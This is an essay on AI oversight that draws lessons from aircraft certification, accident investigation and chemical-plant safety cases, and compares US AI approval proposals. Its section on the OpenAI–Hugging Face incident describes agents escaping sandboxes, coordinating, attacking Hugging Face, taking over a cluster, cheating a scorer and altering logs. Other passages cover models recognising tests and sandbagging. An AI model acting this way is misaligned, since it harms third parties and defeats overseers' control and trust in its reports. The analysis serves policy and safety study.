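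In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX, and the plane crashed into the sea off Indonesia. FAA analysts calculated that, without a fix, there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, bringing the total deaths to 346. China grounded the MAX the next day and Europe the day after, both before the FAA did. The MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months.

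Congress responded in 2020 with a law that kept delegation but tightened it. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and manufacturers that interfere with these employees face fines. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA must review assumptions about pilots before it delegates findings on critical features. The 2024 guide carries out the law's instruction to document failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them.

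The FAA also took over the final certification of each new MAX in 2019 and began returning part of that work to Boeing only in September 2025. But none of these changes stopped a panel from blowing out of a MAX in flight in January 2024, after factory workers had left out four bolts. Aviation rules treat design and production separately because a fault can arise in production, as this one did, rather than in design.

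### Auditors whom the company pays

Private auditors are the nearest AI counterpart to Boeing's delegates. From 2028, Illinois's S.B. 315 will require each large frontier developer to hire one every year. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

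Better rules for hiring auditors can reduce this problem. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to pay for pollution audits. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. An AI regulator could do the same, but it would need its own experts to repeat the tests, and Boeing's case shows that agencies struggle to keep enough of them.

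The Illinois audit is also narrower than certification, because it checks whether the company wrote, published and followed its safety framework, but not whether its models are safe. Boeing's delegates applied a public standard, and the FAA could refuse a certificate if the evidence fell short. An honest AI auditor could approve a company that had followed a weak framework. The 737 MAX also suggests that independent reviewers are of little use without information, since FAA engineers who did not know that MCAS had been made stronger could not object to the change.

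### Testing a model that recognises the test

The FAA requires evidence about the full range of conditions in which an aircraft will operate. An aircraft cannot detect that it is being tested, and a wing under load in a hangar bends as it would in a storm. Frontier models can now often distinguish a test from real use, so they could behave differently when tested. Some diesel cars have done this, though because Volkswagen programmed them to recognise emissions tests. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

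AI should be easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because many copies of a model can run at once. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours, a tester needs about three billion hours without one. A single aircraft would need some 340,000 years to fly that long, but a company running a million copies of a model could finish in about four months. The result would mean little, however, if the model behaved differently in the test than in use, and running the same test for longer would not correct the error.

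Models can also gain abilities after release, when developers or users give them better instructions, new software tools or more time to reason. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that such inexpensive improvements often raised performance as much as increasing training compute at least fivefold. Anyone who makes a major modification to an airliner needs a new approval. The same rule for AI would be harder to enforce because a user can connect a model to a new tool in an afternoon.

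Defenders of the analogy answer that approval can be a series of decisions. Under staged release, a company first gives a model to a small group, monitors the results and then widens access, much as flight tests begin with gentle manoeuvres. If something goes wrong, the company can withdraw the model much faster than an airline can modify a fleet. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it made the model excessively flattering.

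Recall does not work for models whose weights anyone can download, because copies remain in use. Staged release is best at finding failures that appear early and often, and could miss a model that behaves well until it has wider access. Neither measure protects against harm during development.

### Investigation without blame

Under international rules, the sole purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. Congress separated it from the transport department in 1974, partly because government regulators may have contributed to a crash. The board can demand documents and testimony. It uses experts from the manufacturer and the airline but writes the conclusions itself, and courts may not admit its reports as evidence in claims for damages. It cannot change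 the rules, but the FAA must answer its recommendations within 90 days. After the Lion Air crash, it urged the FAA to make manufacturers test their assumptions about how pilots respond to several alarms at once. Prosecutors can still act separately, and Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had deceived the FAA.

Investigators also want reports of near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing, but United had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976, aviation workers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes the names. The FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person reports them within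 ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

AI has no equivalent of either body. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to keep systematic logs of cases in which agents misbehave and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. The researchers would try to establish what "motives" lay behind the behaviour and how training had produced them.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

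In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability and put the agents in separate environments without internet access. Many agents still found ways to message each other and reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

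The agents were trying to score well on the exercises. These included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, which made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the answers by cheating. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to convince the automated scorer that the answers were genuine. They also tried to alter the logs of their own actions. Both efforts were pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found an answer. No human had told the agents to attack anyone, and some noted in their reasoning that they were probably exceeding their task.

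OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot", had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. They closed some of the gaps, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, unaware that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI discovered the connection on 20 July and made it public a day later.

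OpenAI investigated with help from outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and Hugging Face published its own account. OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices and identified about 1,200 agents that had used the improvised message board, as they report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 700 of those agents joined the attack, according to Forlini.

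The three investigators had much less freedom than an air accident board. OpenAI limited them to the events of 7–13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the last stage of the intrusion into its own systems. They could not question the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 to read the transcripts, although one version of it had played a minor part in the attack, and in one case it failed to point out that an agent had been deceptive. OpenAI could also redact the report, but Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. Their report is good evidence of the agents' actions and reasoning that week. The main account of the causes in training is OpenAI's own. The company suspects that it had accidentally rewarded similar cheating, and that agents trained to work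 in teams had continued to work together on tasks they should have done alone.

### What the law required OpenAI to report

In July 2025, only the EU and China required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California began requiring it in January 2026.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Position in July 2026 |
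|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | "Serious incidents" | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm to property | In force, but the EU could not enforce it until 2 August |
| California's S.B. 53 | Specified harms, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
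| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 | The same incidents as in California | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Not in force until January 2027 |

OpenAI told the European Commission about the incident before announcing it, according to officials' remarks carried by Euronext. It is less clear whether OpenAI had to. The AI Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Lawyers disagree about whether the exemption applies when a model escapes from a closed test and attacks a real company, according to MLex (2026). Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI did have to report this incident but that companies may not have to report future ones.

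The duty's severity threshold is also uncertain. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI filed a report when its agents hijacked the wiki, though nobody had shown measurable harm. It filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In October the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

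In the United States, OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of California's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, meaning bodily injury or worse. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Writing in July, they doubted that the incident met every condition. Investigators later described attempts to alter logs, which strengthen the case for deception, though the agents' efforts were mostly aimed at fooling the scorer rather than people, and the link to catastrophe remains open to dispute.

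Even a compulsory report would have contained little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena object that companies would need to know whether a model had been deceptive before deciding whether to report, even though the purpose of reporting is to find that out. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour and security failures before anyone is hurt, including those involving unreleased models, and give agencies the power to investigate. To keep companies from avoiding awkward discoveries, they suggest allowing anonymous, combined reports, much as NASA removes pilots' names from safety reports.

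## Chemical plants: the operator must show that the plant is safe

Chemical plants differ from one another much more than reactors or airliners do, so no authority could write detailed rules for every process. European law instead requires the operator of a dangerous site to explain in writing what could go wrong and why its precautions are good enough. Other British industries call such a document a safety case, and Anthropic has begun to write something similar about its models.

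### Flixborough, Seveso and Bhopal

At Flixborough in eastern England, the chemical company Nypro removed a cracked reactor in the spring of 1974 and joined the reactors on either side of the gap with a temporary pipe. Staff drew the pipe in chalk on the workshop floor and did not calculate whether it would bear the load. The site had no qualified mechanical engineer at the time. On 1 June the pipe gave way and a cloud of flammable vapour exploded, killing 28 people. The local authority had licensed only a small fraction of the flammable liquid on the site.

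Two years later a chemical reactor near Seveso in northern Italy released dioxin over several towns. Nobody died immediately, but nearly 200 people, mostly children, developed a severe skin disease. The company took more than a week to tell officials that the cloud contained dioxin. The European Community responded in 1982 with the first Seveso Directive, which made operators tell the authorities what dangerous substances they held and how they would prevent accidents.

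In December 1984 about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas used to make pesticides, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Managers had switched off the cooling system, workers had disconnected the flare that should have burned off escaping gas, and the remaining equipment could not contain the leak. Europe tightened its directive, and the United States began to write national rules.

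### What operators have to prove

The current directive, Seveso III, has been in force since 2015 and covers about 12,000 sites. Like a compute threshold, it applies above a set quantity. A site with 10 tonnes of chlorine has basic duties, and one with 25 tonnes has stricter "upper-tier" duties. The threshold for methyl isocyanate is 150 kilograms. But the quantity of a known poison is a much better guide to possible harm than the amount of compute used to train a model.

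The operator must be able to prove to the authority at any time that it has taken all necessary measures. At an upper-tier site, it must also submit a safety report. The report describes the possible major accidents and their likelihood, and shows that the plant's design, maintenance and management are adequate. The operator must review it at least every five years. If the precautions are seriously deficient, the authority must prohibit the plant from operating. The directive deals with accidents; chemical weapons are covered by a separate treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention.

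Britain kept these rules after leaving the European Union. Its Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and environmental agencies examine each report and send the operator their conclusions, but do not formally approve the report. Britain is stricter offshore. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, it introduced a rule that no platform may operate until HSE has accepted its safety case.

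American law requires less of the operator. Since 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has required plants with listed chemicals to analyse their hazards, train their workers and review every change of equipment. Such a review would have caught the temporary pipe at Flixborough. To protect the surrounding public, a separate 1996 rule from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires companies to send the agency a risk management plan that includes a worst-case accident. Neither agency has to approve a plant before it starts up, so these rules are binding standards rather than approval requirements.

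The EPA's rule has changed with the party in power. In 2013 ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killing 15 people. The chemical was on neither agency's list. The Obama administration tightened the EPA rule in January 2017, and the Trump administration removed most of the additions in 2019. In 2024 the Biden administration required outside audits after accidents and made some plants consider safer chemicals or processes, but it did not add ammonium nitrate to the list. In March 2025 Trump's EPA announced that it would reconsider those requirements. OSHA asked for comments on a stricter standard in 2013, but more than a decade later it had still not proposed one.

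### As low as reasonably practicable

British operators must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Under a 1949 court ruling, this means they must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. According to guidance HSE published in 2001, a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year for a member of the public, or one in 1,000 for a worker, is normally unacceptable. Below one in a million a year, HSE usually requires no further precautions. Between these limits, the operator has to show that the cost of any further precaution would be grossly disproportionate.

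Suppose a chlorine release from a plant would kill 20 people on average and give the nearest neighbour a one in five chance of dying. The operator is considering automatic shut-off valves that would prevent nine out of ten such releases over the plant's remaining 25 years. Preventing one death is worth £2 million in this example, roughly the value the British government uses for road safety.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
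|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the release now | Estimate | 10⁻⁴ a year |
| Risk to the nearest neighbour | 10⁻⁴ × 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year |
| Deaths that the valves would prevent | 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ × 20 × 25 years | 0.045 |
| Value of preventing them | 0.045 × £2 million | £90,000 |
| Highest cost that is not grossly disproportionate | £90,000 × 5 | £450,000 |

The neighbour's risk lies between the two limits, so the operator must consider the valves. If they cost £300,000, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would not justify them, but the British test requires them. The factor of five is a judgement, as HSE has set no fixed value, though it cites factors from 2 to 10 used in an earlier nuclear inquiry. Once the valves are in place, a water curtain that halved the remaining risk would prevent only 0.0025 deaths, so the operator could refuse to spend more than about £25,000 on it.

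In practice, inspectors first ask whether the plant follows established good practice, and an operator cannot use a calculation to justify doing less. American courts sometimes make a similar comparison after an accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a 1932 ruling against the owner of a tugboat without a radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but it would have cost little compared with the lost cargo. The paper argues that courts could use voluntary AI standards in the same way to decide what a careful developer would have done.

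The calculation gives little guidance on the worst AI risks. At £2 million a life, reducing the chance of eight billion deaths by one in a million would be worth £16 billion, even before applying the factor for gross disproportion. Almost any precaution that achieved this would be justified, but nobody can tell whether a given precaution reduces the risk by one in a million or one in a billion. Good practice, which settles most cases for a chemical plant, is also not yet established for frontier AI.

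### Whether accidents became rarer

The evidence is encouraging but weak. In the ten years to 2013, plants under the EPA's programme reported about 1,500 accidents that caused deaths, injuries or other serious effects, or 150 a year. From 2016 to 2020 they reported 488, or just under 100 a year. The number of plants fell by much less. But the EPA has no comparable count from before its programme began, companies report their own accidents, and equipment also improved for other reasons. In the European Union, operators have reported roughly 30 major accidents a year, or one for every 400 sites.

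There is better evidence on inspections. California's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection, and in 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared them with similar workplaces it had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, with no detectable loss of jobs. But these were mostly ordinary injuries, which are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. BP's refinery in Texas City had a good record on ordinary injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005.

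### Safety cases for AI

A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. The claim must be specific enough to test, unlike "the model is safe." For example, a company might claim that an agent working on its internal systems will not copy its own weights to an outside server. Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out the main arguments for such claims in 2024.

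| Argument | Typical evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inability: the model could not do it | The model fails at the necessary steps, even with good tools and instructions | The tests are too easy, or the model fails them on purpose |
| Containment: safeguards would stop it | Testers make a model attack the safeguards, and monitors catch it | The real model finds a weakness that the testers missed |
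| Trustworthiness: the model would not try | The model behaves well in tests, and researchers find no hidden goals inside it | The model recognises the tests |

Clymer and colleagues added a possible future argument, that a trustworthy AI adviser has judged the system safe. A company can combine several arguments, and the combination is stronger if the arguments do not share a weakness.

Inability is the easiest to show while models are weak. If a model cannot write a working program, evaluators don't need to know its intentions. But a failed test is evidence of inability only if the task was no harder than the dangerous act, so evaluators need harder tasks as models improve. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could no longer set an upper limit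 on its abilities from the tasks alone. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

Anthropic had already turned to other evidence for its February 2026 risk report, including a survey of its staff about what the model could do. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". If METR had relied only on the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

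As the inability argument weakens, companies have to rely more on the other two, which also have problems. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in its filter against requests about chemical and biological weapons, according to the cybersecurity commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). On trustworthiness, METR (2026) warned in March that Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 might be less informative because the model could detect that it was being tested.

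### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that led to catastrophe. METR (2025) agreed, partly because the models' abilities were limited. Ten months later Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

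Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the new rating with eight claims. One, about inability, is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which would let them do harm unnoticed. Another, about trustworthiness, is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, undiscovered misalignment throughout its behaviour. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe. The overall rating therefore depends heavily on these two claims.

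Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking undiscovered misalignment very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. It thinks no single reason supports a claim stronger than "unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they are reasonably independent. If earlier models also recognised their tests, for example, their good record and the current models' good results could be misleading for the same reason.

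In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered whether the risk of catastrophe really was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that it was, mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

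The review was a limited test. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't have the employee-like access that METR later received. They described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

In November, METR, which had more access, reached a similar conclusion about another part of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

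A chemical inspector would judge separately whether a plant is safe and whether its operator has shown that it is. METR concluded, with reservations, that Anthropic's models were safe, but came close to concluding that Anthropic had not shown this. Under the Seveso rules, an operator that had not shown its plant to be safe would have to improve its case, and might have to shut down if the precautions themselves were seriously deficient. Anthropic had no such obligation. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for dropping from the latest version of its safety policy a commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not show that risks were under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

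### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act comes closest to making such a case compulsory. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, but it may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, using criteria such as autonomy, test results and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Kierans and colleagues complain that the Act does not make clear when most of these criteria would be enough to designate a model.

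Companies with such models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that sets out how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets its legal duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

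| Document | What it must contain | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The model's design, training and testing | The Commission's AI Office, on request |
| Training summary | The main kinds of data used | The public |
| Safety framework, under the code | How the company will assess risks and decide which are acceptable | The AI Office |
| Model report, under the code | The risks found, the safeguards, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable | The AI Office, normally by the time of release |

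The model report corresponds to a chemical operator's safety report. It must cover four risks in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, while Seveso III requires chemical operators to review theirs every five years.

The important difference is that HSE publishes its limits for tolerable risk, while AI companies write their own criteria under the code. The companies must justify these criteria to the AI Office, but they do not need its approval before releasing a model. The Act is therefore closer to a binding safety standard than to an approval requirement.

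The duties began in August 2025 and became enforceable a year later, but models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. By the autumn of 2026, enforcement had gone as far as the AI Office sending questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission can fine a company just for giving an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request.

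### When the safety case becomes paperwork

A company can write a convincing safety case for a dangerous system. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The defence company BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod that left about 40% of the hazards unresolved. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years, so those involved assumed that they were safe and treated the safety case as a formality. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found that companies and officials in Japan before the Fukushima accident similarly followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge".

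An honest safety report can also omit the accident that later happens. In 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at Buncefield, an upper-tier fuel depot north of London, and caused an enormous explosion. Neither the operators nor the authorities had thought such an explosion credible there or at similar depots. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they should look instead for ways it could be unsafe.

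Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but replacing the existing kind with shorter "risk cases", written by the people who operate the equipment instead of by contractors. Critics can challenge specific claims in a written argument, even a weak one. METR could find the miscounted answer in Anthropic's survey only because Anthropic had set out its evidence instead of just asserting that the risk was very low.

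Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, thinks that checking safety cases is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects that AI companies' claims are too general to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about loss of control. Cotra argues that outsiders should instead investigate those questions as scientists would, and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, and other scientists could judge whether the evaluators did a good job. Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff will prevent full disclosure. Public investigations of this kind could give the AI Office a body of good practice against which to judge a company's case, which it lacks and chemical inspectors already have.

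## The American dispute over approving AI models before release

No American law requires a company to get permission before it releases an AI model. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models so severely that the company withdrew them from all its customers. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that relied on voluntary review. Anthropic had just proposed letting the government block dangerous models, but under published rules and with a right of appeal. Much of the argument since then has been about what officials should have to prove before they stop a release.

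### Why Amodei moved beyond disclosure

Anthropic had previously supported disclosure laws, including California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why the company had asked only for disclosure. In 2023 and 2024 he already thought that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own. But nobody knew exactly how these risks would appear or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have required useless tests and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had met this problem in its own voluntary safety policy. Amodei wrote that when a list of requirements is fixed, the ones that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the work, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. A company can rewrite its policy much faster than Congress can amend a law. Anthropic wanted disclosure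 to produce the evidence for more precise rules later.

Amodei thinks that evidence now exists. Claude Mythos Preview convinced him that AI could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. He expects biological risks to follow, perhaps soon, and then serious risks from AI acting on its own. He compares today's models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. He therefore wants a regulator like the FAA, with power to block or reverse a release.

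He also thinks this may not be enough, because the most powerful systems may come to look "more like weaponizable nuclear materials", a threat to humanity as well as to public safety. They would then need stricter controls. In June he did not specify those controls, because he thought rules should address dangers as they emerge, but his November 2026 outline is more demanding.

Waiting for evidence makes sense if the first serious failure is survivable. Mythos was a survivable warning because defenders could repair software before criminals had a similar model. People might not be able to recover if an AI system escaped human control, which is one reason supporters of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act want to prohibit superintelligent systems in advance.

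### What Anthropic proposed

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), written mainly for the federal government, would cover companies that develop models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $400 million research budget would be exempt, however capable its model. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year and might eventually replace the compute threshold with one based on capabilities.

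Companies would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of the other three worse. They would publish a safety framework, a risk report at least every six months, and a "system card" for each release that was materially more capable or had materially weaker safeguards. The risk report would also cover any model used only inside the company that was substantially riskier than those on sale. Companies would have to report serious incidents to the agency within 15 days.

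Each company would also have to hire an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, examine the most capable models and publish a review of the company's conclusions. Anthropic acknowledges that companies might look for a lenient evaluator. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that a common fund pay them, much as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution auditors. A government agency could eventually take over the work.

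Anthropic is less definite about blocking models. It says that there should be a way to do so, but it offers options instead of a single recommendation. In the main one, an agency could act in four situations:

- The company has not completed or published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
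- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the company from releasing further covered models until it had corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To guard against abuse, legislators could make the agency go to court for each remedy, forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk, and require it to treat equally capable models alike. If catastrophe were imminent, the agency might act first, but its order would lapse unless a court upheld it. Separate civil penalties for failing to test, publish or report, for which Anthropic suggests no amounts, would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue.

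The framework is weaker than the comparison with the FAA implies. Under Anthropic's main option, a company could publish its system card and release the model the same day, without waiting for official acceptance, and the agency would have to establish a violation afterwards. If legislators also stopped the agency from using its own judgement, it could not act just because its scientists disagreed with a company and an evaluator that had both rated a model safe. It would have to find fault with the paperwork or with the evaluator's qualifications, independence or access.

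### The executive order and the two bills

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, covers only one of Anthropic's four risks. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance.

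An earlier draft of the order had provided for 90 days. Trump put off signing it after objections from the industry and from his former AI adviser David Sacks, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the final order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", according to King & Spalding's *White House issues executive order on AI innovation and security*. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* predicted that it would have more effect, because a company that refused to take part might attract national security scrutiny. Outsiders could not easily judge the order's likely effect because the detailed rules for the reviews were still unpublished on 9 September, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release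 them.

In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have tried to write a binding law. Their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has the same date as the executive order and combines rules for frontier models with measures on jobs, fraud, cybersecurity and research. On 23 July they introduced a revised version of the frontier rules as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill went to two House committees. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

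Both texts apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and both rely on private "independent verification organisations" that the government would license. The July bill differs from the draft in several ways:

- It reserves continuous checks by a licensed verifier for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The draft's highest tier began at $500 million in annual revenue.
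- It no longer counts every failure of a model's safeguards as a reportable incident. It still counts any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face incident.
- It adds a power to stop dangerous models, for which the draft had no section.

The verifier would report at least every six months on how well the company controlled catastrophic risk, including the risk from models used only internally. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would correct any weaknesses, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether the plan was enough. A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

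The secretary could then suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it based on a new finding. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so companies could not avoid it by slightly modifying the model.

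For most other violations, the maximum fine would be $1 million a day. A company with a turnover of $50 billion would owe at most $365 million, or 0.7% of its turnover, for a violation lasting a year. The fine for defying an emergency order could be ten times as high, and anyone who wilfully defied one could face ten years in prison.

The bill's safety standard is looser than those for reactors and aircraft. A company's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a company expects benefits worth $50 billion from a model that has a 1% chance of causing an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, or $10 billion if each life is valued at $10 million, so the model passes. The bill does not prescribe this calculation, and the regulator could give more weight to very large disasters. But the bill's definition does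 not require regulators to consider whether an affordable precaution could reduce the 1% risk, as they would under British law.

### How the proposals compare with state law

According to CSIS, the strictest state proposals failed, and the more modest ones that became law resemble what companies were already doing. New York's legislature, for example, voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the ban's removal. California and New York apply their main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

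| | Anthropic's framework | Executive order | FRONTIER Act | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposal | In force | In committee | California's in force; New York's and Illinois's from January 2027 |
| Which models | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above a classified level of hacking ability | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP in California and New York |
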